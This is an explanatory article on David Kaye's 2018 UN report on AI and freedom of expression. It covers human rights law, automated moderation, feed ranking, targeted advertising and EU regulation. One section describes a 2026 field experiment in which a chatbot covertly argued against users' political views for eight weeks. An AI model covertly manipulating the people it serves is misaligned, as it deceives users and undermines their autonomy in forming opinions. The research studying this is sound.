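# David Kaye's 2018 UN report on artificial intelligence and freedom of expression

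## The report, its author and the law it applies

David Kaye's *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2018) explains how international human rights law applies to the artificial intelligence (AI) that ranks search results and news feeds, removes posts and targets advertisements. Kaye wrote the 22-page report (A/73/348) as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression and addressed it to the UN General Assembly. He argues that existing human rights law covers AI: states have treaty obligations when they buy, use or regulate it, and companies have responsibilities when they build it into their platforms. He bases his recommendations, which include impact assessments and remedies for users, on that claim.

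The report's title is only the name of Kaye's mandate, so the document number helps distinguish it from a report with almost the same title that he sent to the UN Human Rights Council in April 2018. That report was about content moderation, which means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules or the law, and removing or restricting them. Commentators who cite Kaye's "2018 report" often mean the earlier one.

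### What a Special Rapporteur is

The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints each Special Rapporteur as an independent expert to report on one subject or country. *Independent Human Rights Experts*, a February 2025 review by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 46 mandates on subjects and 14 on countries, some of them held by five-person working groups. The experts serve for at most six years, draw no salary and are not UN staff. They visit countries, write to governments about alleged violations and publish thematic studies such as A/73/348. The UN pays for some staff and travel, and the experts often need outside money for the rest.

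The UN Human Rights Council appointed Kaye as Special Rapporteur in June 2014, and he served through July 2020, according to PEN America's short biography, *David Kaye*. He is a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and began his career in the legal office of the US State Department, according to the Reuters Institute's *David Kaye*. He could write about AI because the tasks listed in the Council's resolution *Mandate of the Special Rapporteur* (2008) include giving views on the advantages and challenges of new communication technologies. In *Freedom of opinion and expression* (2017), the Council renewed the mandate for three years and asked for annual reports to both itself and the General Assembly, which is why Kaye produced two thematic reports in 2018.

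Neither report binds anyone. The 2017 resolution only urges states to consider the expert's recommendations favourably. The Press Council of South Africa's *From Special Rapporteurs to expert working groups* (2025), a guide to using the system, describes such recommendations as the experts' own views and not official UN statements. A thematic report's weight comes from the law it interprets, since the treaties bind the states that have ratified them.

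Interpretations of this kind sometimes become accepted law. Elvira Domínguez-Redondo, in *Human Rights through the Backdoor*, gives the example of Peter Kooijmans, the first Special Rapporteur on torture, who in 1986 became the first UN monitor to treat rape as a method of torture. Later rapporteurs and courts repeatedly confirmed his reading. But she also describes two rapporteurs who reached opposite conclusions about the Danish newspaper cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. The expert on racism condemned the cartoons as racist, while the expert on religious freedom was much more cautious about limiting speech. They differed partly because they started from different treaty provisions. One rapporteur's reading is therefore evidence of what the law means, but it is weaker evidence on new questions, which include much of what Kaye wrote about AI.

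### How Kaye came to write it

The report grew out of a companion report on content moderation, *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (Kaye, 2018, document A/HRC/38/35), in which Kaye asked what rules companies should apply to the material their users post. Most platforms judged posts by their own "community standards". Kaye thought these were vague and unpredictable, and proposed that companies write human rights principles directly into their terms of service (para. 45). Automation was only a small part of his argument. He accepted that software could match known images of child sexual abuse, but doubted that the same technique could handle "extremist" material, where the meaning of a post depends on its context (para. 33).

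A/73/348 is broader than the companion report in two ways. It examines moderation alongside two other uses of AI, the ranking and personalization of content and the targeting of advertisements. It also covers governments as buyers and users of AI systems, whereas the companion report treated them mainly as the source of laws and removal demands. In paragraph 2, Kaye says the report aims to define the key terms, identify the relevant human rights law, and offer preliminary recommendations so that human rights considerations are "baked into" the technology's development. He adds that it "does not pretend to be the last word". His successor, Irene Khan, returned to the subject in a report she presented to the Council in June 2026, according to GICJ (2026), a Geneva human rights organisation.

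Kaye gathered less evidence specifically for the AI report than for its companion. For the companion report he received 21 submissions from states and 29 from others, and he visited the headquarters of Facebook, Google, Twitter, Reddit and GitHub. For the AI report he credits the expert input to that earlier project and one further consultation, in Geneva in June 2018. The UN's programme for the meeting, *Expert consultation with the Special Rapporteur on the Freedom of Opinion* (2018), places it at the Palais Wilson on 18 and 19 June. Brown, Rizvi and Kim noted in their preview of the Council session that he was due to present the companion report on 19 June. The AI report's footnotes rely heavily on journalism, academic work and studies by other institutions.

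A European Union grant supported the Geneva consultation. The UN Human Rights Council's list of outside funding for 2018 also shows EU money for a joint project of three rapporteurs, including Kaye, but it is unclear whether this was the same grant. Kaye criticized EU policy in the companion report, where he named the European Commission's call for active filtering of illegal content among the measures that put freedom of expression at risk (para. 16). He discussed automated filters again in the AI report.

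Kaye thanks Carly Nyst and Amos Toh for "essential research and drafting". Toh was his legal adviser, and Nyst had co-written a study of state-sponsored trolling that the report cites. The cover is dated 29 August 2018, with a note that Kaye submitted the text after the deadline to reflect recent developments. The UN reissued it on 26 October "for technical reasons". *UN Special Rapporteur analyses AI’s impact on human rights* (2018), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, puts the report's public release in October, when Kaye spoke to the General Assembly about it. Some writers therefore date the report to August and others to October.

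### Opinion, expression and the three-part test

The main treaty the report applies is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), which 170 states had ratified by April 2018. Article 19 of the Covenant protects freedom of opinion and freedom of expression, which sound alike but work very differently.

Article 19(1) protects freedom of opinion, the right to hold opinions without interference. The right is absolute, and Kaye quotes the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, as saying that it "permits no exception or restriction" (para. 22). It extends to forming an opinion by one's own reasoning. So far the law has been concerned with coercion, and Kaye's examples are forced neurological interventions, indoctrination programmes and threats of violence (para. 23). The mildest case he cites is *Yong Joo-Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003),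 in which the Committee found that inducements of preferential treatment can also interfere with opinion if they are coercive. A personalized news feed does not closely resemble any of these. Kaye acknowledges this, writing that the novelty of the issue and the lack of case law leave "more questions than answers" (para. 26).

Article 19(2) protects freedom of expression, the right to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and in any medium. Someone reading search results has this right as much as someone who wrote one of the pages listed. States may restrict it only under the conditions in article 19(3), which lawyers call the three-part test. Kaye summarizes the test in paragraph 28 and gives a fuller account in paragraph 7 of the companion report.

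The first condition is legality. A state must adopt the restriction publicly, through its regular legal process, and word it precisely enough to separate lawful from unlawful speech and to limit officials' discretion. Independent courts should generally oversee it. A secret rule fails this condition, and a law against "extremism" that never defines the word is likely to fail it too because, as Kaye points out, it lets the authorities press companies to remove content on questionable grounds (para. 23 of the companion report).

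The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim. The only aims the Covenant allows are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security or public order, and public health or morals, so a government cannot restrict expression just to spare itself embarrassment. The Human Rights Committee also warns states against basing "public morals" on a single tradition.

The last requirement is necessity and proportionality. The state must show that its measure protects the aim, or is likely to, and that it restricts expression as little as possible. The companion report gives an example from company rules rather than legislation. Some platforms required real names to reduce abuse, but this exposed activists who relied on pseudonyms, and its effect on abuse was doubtful. Kaye suggests that a narrow ban on impersonating other people may protect users' identities and reputations with less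 harm (para. 30).

A restriction must pass all three parts of the test, even if a state imposes it under article 20(2) of the Covenant. That article obliges states to ban people from promoting hatred based on nationality, race or religion when doing so incites others to discrimination, hostility or violence.

Much therefore depends on which right an AI system affects. A government might, for example, order platforms to show every user certain political stories. If the order only affects what people can say and read, the government may try to defend it under the three-part test. If it interferes with how people form their opinions, the government can't justify it on grounds of public order. Freedom of opinion is therefore the stronger ground for objecting to AI curation, but it is also harder to establish, because nobody has settled where ordinary influence ends and interference begins. Kaye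 observes that newspapers have always chosen their front pages to shape what readers think about (para. 24).

### What states owe and what companies owe

The Covenant binds states, and Kaye draws several duties from it in paragraphs 19 and 20. States must not interfere with opinion and expression, must promote both rights, and must protect people from private parties who infringe them. To meet the last duty, a state can pass laws, attach conditions to the AI it buys, set up self-regulation or shared regulation, or help companies learn to take these rights seriously.

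For companies, Kaye relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the Guiding Principles), which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011 as a standard of conduct for all businesses everywhere. Paragraph 21 applies them to AI. A company should publicly commit to respecting users' rights in all its AI applications and avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should investigate the actual and potential effects of its systems, act to prevent or reduce harmful ones, keep those effects under review in consultation with people outside the company, and offer accessible remedies.

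Kaye introduces this list as responsibilities "under human rights law", but they are not legal duties. In the companion report he states that the Guiding Principles are non-binding, and bases the case for adopting them on the companies' "overwhelming role in public life" (para. 10). The three-part test of legality, necessity and legitimacy governs states. Kaye asks companies to hold their own rules to the same standards, but they are free to decline. When the AI report tells companies that they "must" do something, the word therefore expresses an expected standard, which becomes enforceable only where a state has written it into law.

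The report's legal chapter also covers the Covenant's rules on privacy, non-discrimination and effective remedy, which matter mostly for how AI systems gather data and how people can challenge those systems.

### What Kaye meant by artificial intelligence

Kaye defines AI broadly, as a "constellation" of processes and technologies that allow computers to complement or replace specific tasks that people would otherwise perform, such as making decisions and solving problems (para. 3). He dislikes the term because it suggests that machines can operate by the concepts and rules of human intelligence, which he says they cannot, but he keeps it because companies and governments use it. AI relies on algorithms, which are computer code that turns data into conclusions or other outputs, and on machine learning, in which developers use datasets to train algorithms to recognize and help solve problems.

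Kaye considered artificial general intelligence, a computer system that approaches or surpasses human intelligence across many domains, "still-distant" (para. 4). For the foreseeable future he expected progress in narrow AI, meaning systems that perform programmed tasks in specific domains, such as voice assistants, customer service chatbots, translation tools, self-driving cars and search engines. By late 2026, his focus on separate, single-purpose systems no longer fits the field, because one general-purpose model can translate a document, answer a customer, search the web and write software, and its developer need not have planned for each use. Whether such models count as general intelligence depends on the definition.

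Kaye next addresses human responsibility for AI. People design AI systems, set their objectives and, depending on the application, select and label the data. They also "always determine the application and use of AI outputs", including how far those outputs replace human decisions. If that is right, someone can always be held to account. Kaye was blunter in Orange's interview *Safeguarding human rights in the age of AI*, where he called AI a tool like any other, whose potential harms come from human and corporate choices at the design stage.

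In paragraphs 6 to 8, Kaye discusses three features of AI that call for scrutiny on human rights grounds. The first is automation, which removes people from parts of a decision. His example is a border system that flags travellers by criminal history or visa status. It might be fairer than an officer who judges by ethnicity or dress, but the criminal records may already contain the bias it was meant to remove, and officials who trust the system may stop checking its results. The second is data analysis. Given enough data, an AI system can identify people in supposedly anonymized records, and it can find correlations that don't reflect causes.

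Adaptability is the feature that fits least well with the rest of Kaye's account. Machine-learning systems change as they take in data, as when a smart home device keeps learning from a household's speech, and some reach conclusions their programmers did not foresee. Kaye sees both promise and risk in this unpredictability. He warns that as humans are "progressively excluded" from defining a system's objectives and outputs, it becomes harder to explain what the system did, foresee harm and provide a remedy (para. 8). This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 4, where humans always decide how to use what the system produces. The two passages are consistent if paragraph 4 is about who is responsible and paragraph 8 is about who has practical control, but Kaye does not draw that distinction himself.

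## What the report says AI does to speech and opinion

Kaye focuses on three uses of AI: ranking and personalizing what people see, moderating what they post, and profiling them so that advertisers can target them (paras. 9–18). He did not study any of these uses himself, so the strength of each claim depends on the work he cites for it.

### Search results and personalized feeds

A system that personalizes a feed uses data about the user, such as browsing history and demographic details, and data about the available posts, including automated estimates of their subject and emotional tone. It predicts how engaging each post will be for that user and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Search engines rank pages similarly and also complete the query as the user types. A low-ranked page may get almost no readers.

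Kaye accepts that people need some help finding information online, because there is far too much for anyone to sort through, and he expects personalization to bring people information in more languages. He objects mainly to what companies optimize for. If a company ranks posts by engagement, an inflammatory or false post that keeps people scrolling can appear above an accurate but duller one. Small publishers that get few clicks become hard to find, and people who run bots or use popular hashtags can push their own posts up (para. 12). This affects freedom of expression because the right covers seeking and receiving information, and people can't seek out a story they don't know exists.

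Kaye's evidence on feeds is thin. He cites a *New York Times* opinion article by Zeynep Tufekci about YouTube and a book by James Williams, a former Google employee, for the claim that platforms promote inflammatory material. These sources help explain why a company might promote such material, but they cannot establish how much a feed narrows what people see compared with what they would have chosen anyway. Kaye is suitably cautious, writing that personalization "may" reduce exposure to diverse views and conceding that all sorts of social settings do the same. He also notes that some platforms had recently promised to rank by quality instead of engagement, and that without better disclosure outsiders could not tell whether this had changed anything.

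### Moderation by software

Companies moderate content using several techniques that fail in different ways. In hash-matching, software computes a digital fingerprint of each upload and compares it with those of images and videos that reviewers have already judged. This works well for copies of known child abuse images, but it cannot detect new material or show why someone is posting a file. Keyword filters look for words on a list, so users can evade them with substitutes such as "unalive" for "suicide". Classifiers are more flexible. Developers train them on posts that people have labelled as acceptable or not, and the classifier then scores each new post. The company decides which scores lead to removal or review by a human moderator.

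In 2018 companies argued that they had too many posts for people to check, and some claimed that software was more accurate. Governments were also pushing for automation, and the European Commission had just recommended automatic filters for terrorist content, with human review in some cases (para. 14). Kaye expected these filters to remove too much, because a company loses very little by removing a post wrongly. He thought the mistakes would harm vulnerable groups most, because the training data often misrepresents their speech (para. 15). Adding human reviewers might not help much, since people tend to defer to a machine's decision (para. 16).

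His best-known example is DeepText, Instagram's comment filter. According to Kaye, it identified "Mexican" as a slur because the word appeared in its training data alongside "illegal". His only source for this is a 2017 *Wired* article about Instagram's Kevin Systrom. A single case could at most illustrate how bias gets into a classifier, not how often this happens. Kaye has better support for the general mechanism in a 2017 *Science* article by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who found that software that learns word meanings from ordinary text also picks up human-like biases.

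Kaye goes further in paragraph 29, writing that software, unlike a person, cannot yet take into account the culture a post comes from, detect irony or analyze a post closely enough to recognize hate speech. Developers were already working on this in 2018. A footnote in the report describes how DeepText used the relationship between two users to work out whether a rude comment was a joke between friends.

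Large language models have since made that flat statement out of date. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) suggests that a better grasp of context is perhaps their main advantage over older classifiers. She cites Fillies and Paschke, who found that a language model given the surrounding text could decode up to 98.5% of deliberately altered words.

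Understanding a post better does not guarantee good moderation, however. Wisniak also cites a 2024 test by Kolla and colleagues, in which a language-model moderator correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke the rules. Although the system missed more than half of the violations, it could still cause the wrongful removals Kaye feared, because most posts on a platform are acceptable. Suppose that 10,000 posts in a million break the rules. At those rates the system would catch 4,310 of them and wrongly flag about 76,000 acceptable posts, so roughly 95% of its flags would be mistakes. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the best systems of 2026, but even a small error rate produces many wrongful removals at this scale.

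Wisniak expects language models to moderate content worst in crises, when new slurs and references appear that were absent from their training data, and in languages that their developers covered poorly. She cites models that developers had tuned not to answer questions in English about the European Parliament elections, but that still gave wrong answers in other languages. This example involves chatbots answering questions, so it suggests a similar gap in moderation but doesn't measure one. Moderators of any kind can also misjudge slurs that a group has reclaimed, because the meaning depends on who is speaking. Where many platforms build on the same few models, they may all make the same mistakes.

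Kaye's warning about unequal treatment has therefore held up better than his claim about irony. Better software also creates a problem that he did not dwell on, because a highly accurate filter that enforces a repressive law does more damage to free expression than a clumsy one. Wisniak points out that a government could use a model's ability to process context to find dissent that a keyword filter would miss.

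### A worked example: the deleted news video

An invented case shows how the Covenant's three-part test applies to automated removal. A small news page posts a video of a market bombing in which a reporter describes the attack and names the dead. The armed group responsible filmed some of the footage, and its flag is visible. A classifier for terrorist propaganda scores the video 0.94, above the company's removal threshold of 0.9, and the system removes it within seconds. The flag and the explosion were enough to produce that score, regardless of what the reporter said. Wisniak cites a similar real case, the removal of Syrian war footage from YouTube, as an example of how automated moderation harms journalists and people who document abuses.

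If a national law orders platforms to filter out "extremist" videos and fines them for each one they miss, removing a video is a state restriction on expression. The state has to justify it, even though a company's software carried it out.

The law is public, but if it never defines "extremist", the people running the news page cannot tell whether war reporting is allowed, and the measure fails the requirement of legality. A precise definition with an exemption for journalism would help. Even then, a pattern inside the classifier would have decided what happened to this video, and that pattern might not match the text of the law.

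The aim is easier to defend, since preventing terrorism falls under national security and public order.

The government would probably lose on necessity and proportionality, because it would have to show that no less intrusive measure would work. The law could instead require a person to check a news outlet's video before the platform removes it, or let the platform put the video behind a warning screen. It could also limit automatic removal to copies of known propaganda, although this might still catch the market video if the group's own footage were already in the database. The fines weaken the government's case further because they apply only to missed videos, which gives the company a reason to set its threshold low and accept many wrongful deletions. Those deletions harm viewers as well as the news page, and the test also protects viewers' right to receive the report.

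If there were no such law and the company chose to install the filter itself, it would be free to ban all violent footage, including news, because the Covenant does not bind companies. Wisniak takes the usual view that platforms may set stricter rules than human rights law would allow a state, but should still respect necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination when they write and enforce them. Under the Guiding Principles, the three-part test can be used to assess the company's conduct. This would mean checking whether the company had published a clear rule on war footage, and whether it was trying to prevent incitement or only to keep advertisers happy, which is not an aim the Covenant recognizes. The company would probably fail on necessity for the same reasons as the state, because it could have used a reviewer or a warning screen. But unless national law gave the news page a right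 it could enforce, the page could only complain that the company had failed to meet an international standard.

Either way, whoever defends the removal has to be able to explain it. Wisniak notes that automated moderation often isn't transparent enough to show that a removal meets the test.

Real cases may fall between these two versions. Kaye warns of "a very real risk" that states will hand ever more censorship and surveillance to companies (para. 44). An official might privately urge a platform to do more about extremist videos, and the platform might lower its threshold in response. This version is in principle the easiest to condemn, because a state restriction with no law behind it fails the test, but the news page would first have to prove that the official made the request.

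### Profiling and targeted advertising

Advertising systems use records of what people do online, data that companies buy from brokers, and guesses about things people have never disclosed, such as their religion, health, sexual orientation or politics (para. 34). The systems predict who is likely to respond to a message, and advertisers pay to reach those people. Political campaigns can target voters the same way, a practice Kaye calls "microtargeting".

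Privacy is the right most directly at stake, and Kaye describes it as a gateway to freedom of opinion and expression (para. 33). People may decide not to search for information about an illness or a banned party if they suspect the search will end up in a profile. International standards allow interference with privacy only if it is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and data protection rules rely heavily on consent. Kaye argues that AI makes consent meaningless in practice, because companies reuse old data for new purposes and infer new data. People cannot easily correct a company's guess about them if they do not know the company has made it (para. 35).

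Some of the report's strongest evidence shows that targeting can also discriminate. In 2017 reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found that companies were using Facebook to hide job advertisements from older workers, and that Facebook still let housing advertisers exclude users by race. The reporters also bought discriminatory advertisements themselves. Advertisers chose whom to exclude in these cases, so the fault lay more in how Facebook had built and policed its advertising tools than in anything a machine had learned. Kaye also cites a machine-learning failure, facial recognition that makes errors up to 20% of the time for women and people with darker skin. His figures come from a conference talk, and the errors affect expression only indirectly, for example if a search engine uses the technology to sort images (para. 38).

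Kaye's claim that political microtargeting is creating "a curated worldview inhospitable to pluralistic political discourse" (para. 18) is weaker, and he cites nothing for it. Tailoring a message also seems to add less than campaigners hope. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI and found that all changed attitudes, but found no evidence that microtargeted messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. This weakens the fear that targeting gives campaigns a special power over individual voters, but it doesn't address Kaye's other complaint, that different groups of voters may never see what a campaign tells everyone else.

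### When curation becomes interference

Kaye's most ambitious argument is about the right to form an opinion. Because that right is absolute, the only dispute is over what counts as interfering with it.

Kaye concentrates on search, where a few companies handle nearly all queries, which makes it very hard for users to avoid algorithmic ranking. The companies encourage users to think that the top results are the most relevant or objective, but reveal little about how they choose them (para. 25). A newspaper's front page also influences its readers, but they know that an editor chose it and can buy another paper. These practices are still less coercive than the pressure in *Yong Joo-Kang*, where South Korea offered prisoners better treatment and possible parole if they changed their political opinions. Kaye asks for more research and for "meaningful information" from companies about how they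 curate content (para. 26).

Evelyn Aswad, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, took up the invitation in *Losing the Freedom to Be Human* (2020). She concludes that freedom of opinion includes the right not to reveal one's opinions, not to be punished for them, and not to have others manipulate or coerce how one forms them. Later scholarship lists much the same elements. Teo (2024), in *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, also applies them to freedom of thought, which she treats as largely interchangeable with freedom of opinion.

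Aswad notes that the Covenant's privacy article forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, while its article on opinion forbids interference without qualification, so the protection of opinion should be unusually broad. Read literally, however, the opinion article would outlaw all advertising and advocacy, which she considers unreasonable. She therefore proposes counting influence as a violation only if it is deliberate, the person has not consented to it, and it either overwhelms their mental autonomy or manipulates their reasoning.

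The drafting history only partly supports this. Zechariah Chafee, the professor who persuaded delegates to add "without interference" to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, had in mind the US Congress's pursuit of communists, and worried about governments forcing people to disclose their opinions and punishing them for their beliefs. For manipulation, Aswad relies more on a British delegate's argument in 1950 that government curation of information could affect opinions as people form them, and on Manfred Nowak's standard commentary on the Covenant, which condemns influence without consent through "coercion, threat or similar, unauthorized means". The Human Rights Committee's guidance prohibits "any form of effort to coerce" opinion. Aswad reads "coerce" to include manipulation, partly because of a dictionary definition, and this is probably the weakest step in her argument.

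Aswad's test would clearly cover a company that secretly adjusted its search results to help a candidate, provided that the adjustment manipulated users' reasoning. An ordinary feed is a harder case because it is doubtful that the company influences opinion deliberately. It intends to keep people scrolling, and any change in their politics may be a side effect. Aswad argues that platforms deliberately undermine users' control over their own attention, which she regards as part of mental autonomy. She also doubts that people freely consent to products designed to be compulsive. But she says only that these practices raise "sobering questions" about infringement.

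An obvious objection is that "manipulation" restates the problem. Chatham House's *Mental Autonomy Must be Preserved as Tech Advances* (2020) credits Aswad with helping to work out what the right means, but still calls for research and court guidance on where legitimate persuasion ends and manipulation begins. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) adopts a common answer, that persuasion offers reasons people can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving them. This distinction is more useful for judging a conversation than a feed, because the order of posts neither gives a reason nor makes a false claim.

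Under a broad definition of manipulation, courts might have to condemn much ordinary marketing, because they could not ask whether an interference was proportionate, as they can with freedom of expression. A narrow definition might leave out the feeds and search results that worried Kaye.

### How much hidden influence changes opinions

Kaye's concern about opinion is largely about influence that people cannot see. He writes that AI must not "invisibly supplant, manipulate or interfere with" people's ability to form opinions (para. 58). Researchers can test how far hidden influence changes minds.

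In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one randomly assigned group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points.

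This is good evidence that a hidden slant in a tool people use for weeks need not change their views much. One likely reason is limited exposure, since the slant could appear only when the topic came up. The researchers draw a similar lesson about open persuasion. It works well in survey experiments, but outside the laboratory people don't have to sit through a chatbot's arguments.

A feed determines which topics people see, without waiting for them to raise one. It can show someone posts on one subject every day for years, many of them from friends or trusted sources, and leave out other subjects. An experiment on attitudes to one policy cannot detect whether people have stopped hearing about an issue. That is closer to what Kaye feared when he wrote about AI shaping what people "even know to consume" (para. 11). A direct test would randomly assign users to different rankings of the same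 pool of posts, then compare what they know, what they believe and which issues they think are important. Until someone measures those things, the 1-point result is a reason to doubt the more dramatic claims about covert persuasion, but it is a poor estimate of what feeds do. Even a 1-point effect could decide a close election if it held across the whole electorate.

The experiment's results are also awkward for Aswad's test. Her test seems designed to catch conduct such as a commercial chatbot secretly arguing against its users' politics, which would be deliberate, non-consensual and arguably manipulative. But an open conversation in which the user knows the chatbot is trying to persuade them would normally be lawful, and in this study it changed opinions about ten times as much.

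## What the report asks of states and companies

Companies and governments were publishing many ethics codes for AI in 2018, and Kaye thought their enthusiasm for these codes often implied resistance to regulation based on human rights (para. 46). He was troubled that a British parliamentary committee had produced a 200-page report on AI without mentioning human rights. He accepted that an ethics code can help engineers work through a particular problem, but argued that it should only supplement human rights law, because that law binds every state (paras. 46, 48 and 65).

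The argument works better against governments than against companies, whose human rights responsibilities are voluntary, like their ethics codes. Even so, a company that replaces its ethics code with a human rights policy loses some freedom to set its own standard. It can define "fairness" to suit its product, but the Covenant comes with a text, a test for restrictions and decades of interpretation. The Covenant limits companies less on unsettled questions, such as how far a feed may shape opinion.

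Kaye repeats his companion report's proposal on terms of service and extends it to companies' internal policies and their guidance for engineers. The terms of service probably matter most, because platforms in the EU made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires companies to give due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce those terms (article 14).

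That Act and the EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, contain provisions similar to most of Kaye's recommendations. This does not show that he influenced them, since he took many of the ideas from others. AI Now, a research institute, had already proposed impact assessments for public agencies, and a Council of Europe study had discussed several ways to audit secret algorithms.

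### Before anyone uses the system

Kaye asks governments to consult the public before buying an AI system from a private vendor (para. 54). Companies should consult before finalizing a product, and again before introducing an existing one in a new country (para. 68). Both should hear from human rights groups, affected communities and people whom such systems often overlook. He does not say what should happen if the public objects, so a government could ignore the objections and still have done what he asks. Neither EU law contains a general duty to consult the public before buying or launching an AI system.

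Before they buy, develop or use an AI system, states and companies should also carry out a human rights impact assessment, a study of how the system may affect people's rights (para. 53). The organization examines its own plans, and outside researchers test its assumptions. Suppose a city wants software that flags threatening posts about officials. Its own review would set out whose posts the software scans and what the police do when a post is flagged. Outside researchers could then test the software on harmless protest slogans in several languages and see which ones it flags. The city could still decide not to buy it. Kaye wants states to look especially at the effects on racial and religious minorities, political opponents and activists (para. 62).

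The closest EU rule for that city is the fundamental rights impact assessment in article 27 of the AI Act. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers when they use systems that the Act lists as high-risk. It will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) notes that the assessment was kept despite pressure to weaken or remove it. However, organizations may cross-refer to their data protection assessments, and EDRi worries that this could become a shortcut. A privacy study of the city's software could miss the main danger, which is that people stop criticizing officials.

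Ordinary content moderation and feed ranking are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Digital Services Act's risk assessment is the counterpart for these, and it is already in force for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect, these companies must assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and then reduce them (articles 34 and 35). The companies write the assessments themselves, and outsiders mostly scrutinize them later, through audits. Kaye made no exception for size, but the act does not place this duty on smaller platforms.

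Kaye's recommendations on discrimination also start at the design stage. Companies should correct datasets that leave people out, remove discriminatory data, compensate for historical bias and keep checking the system's results (paras. 52 and 67). Checking results conflicts with his concern for privacy. A platform can't tell whether its filter removes more posts by Muslims unless it knows or guesses which users are Muslim, and Kaye objects to companies making such guesses (para. 34). EU lawmakers have faced the same problem. Orrick says the Omnibus gives organizations a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, while EDRi says the changes on sensitive data weaken or complicate safeguards.

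### Audits and trade secrets

An assessment made before launch soon goes out of date, so Kaye also wants independent experts to audit systems regularly while they are in use. Governments should submit their own systems to audits and require companies to do the same (paras. 62 and 63). Companies should make their code "fully auditable" even if the law does not require it, and publish the audit results (para. 69).

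Companies object that audits would expose their trade secrets. Kaye concedes they may have a point, but argues that a vendor selling to a public agency cannot refuse to explain its system, because the agency has to account for its own decisions (para. 55). He also lists ways to audit a system without publishing it (para. 56).

One option is escrow, in which the company deposits its algorithm with outside experts who examine it and keep it confidential. But companies update their algorithms constantly, as Kaye notes elsewhere (para. 40), so the deposited copy may soon differ from the one in use. The company would have to deposit each significant version and show that it was running that version.

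Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could help with the second task. A platform could publish a sealed digital fingerprint of its classifier and later prove that the same classifier had scored every post, without showing anyone how it works. This could expose a secret exemption for a favoured politician. But it could not prove that the classifier was right to remove a war report, because nobody has defined "right" in a way that a mathematical proof can check. Kaye says only that such proofs "could conceivably" be generated.

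He also suggests giving regulators confidential access, as Australia and New Zealand do with gambling machines. Those machines are easier to audit than a moderation system because a regulator can compare their payouts with the stated odds.

Under article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, posts its audit reports on its EU transparency page, *Avrupa Birliği* (2026), along with accounts of how it acted on the auditors' recommendations. These audits check whether a company has met its duties under the Act, a narrower question than whether its AI respects human rights. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the reports that companies had published and found that results were steadily improving but that companies still struggled with content moderation and transparency reporting (*2024 DSA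 audit reports benchmark*, 2026).

Kaye calls for auditable code, but in paragraph 50 he advises companies to explain a system's existence, purpose and impact instead of its source code and training data. The two passages are consistent if they concern different audiences, since users need a plain explanation and auditors need technical access. Paragraph 50 is still muddled, because Kaye recommends simple explanations of a system's "inputs and outputs", then two sentences later lists inputs and outputs among the things companies need not focus on.

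The word "code" is a bigger problem, because a machine-learning classifier's code reveals little about which posts it will remove. That depends on what the classifier learned from its training data. An auditor would learn more by running thousands of test posts through the system. Kaye acknowledges that disclosing an algorithm may not explain its decisions (para. 40), but his recommendation to companies does not specify the data and test access that auditors would need.

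### Telling people and giving them a choice

Kaye asks governments and companies to tell people when an automated system is making a decision about them, whether a person reviews it, and broadly how it works (para. 49). He compares this to the signs that warn of security cameras, and suggests pop-up boxes. When a system ranks every post in a feed, people would probably close the pop-up without reading it, as they do with other pop-ups. Kaye also asks companies to tell people when their data will feed an AI system, so that they can decide whether to consent. This is hard to reconcile with his own view that AI makes such consent meaningless.

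Kaye writes that users need "knowledge, choice and control" (para. 58), but his detailed recommendations mostly provide knowledge. The Digital Services Act goes further on choice, requiring platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use (article 27) and the largest platforms to offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user (article 38). *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (Pirkova, Kettemann and colleagues, 2021), a manual for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, proposed letting people opt out of all automated decision-making. That would be hard to apply to a feed, because even a list of the newest posts needs software to sort it.

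The Act's closest counterpart for moderation is the statement of reasons (article 17). A platform that removes a post, limits its visibility or suspends an account must generally tell the user why, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision. This matters most for reduced visibility, which a user may otherwise never notice. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* analyzed 439 million of them from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and uniformly across the EU and its associated countries.

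### What removal figures can show

Kaye uses "radical transparency" to mean disclosure that lets outsiders scrutinize and challenge a system throughout its life. In paragraph 51 he asks companies and governments to publish how much content AI removes, how often human moderators approve removals that AI suggests, how often users contest removals, and how often they succeed. He also wants data on what content the systems display, who pays for advertisements, and where a system is known to fail.

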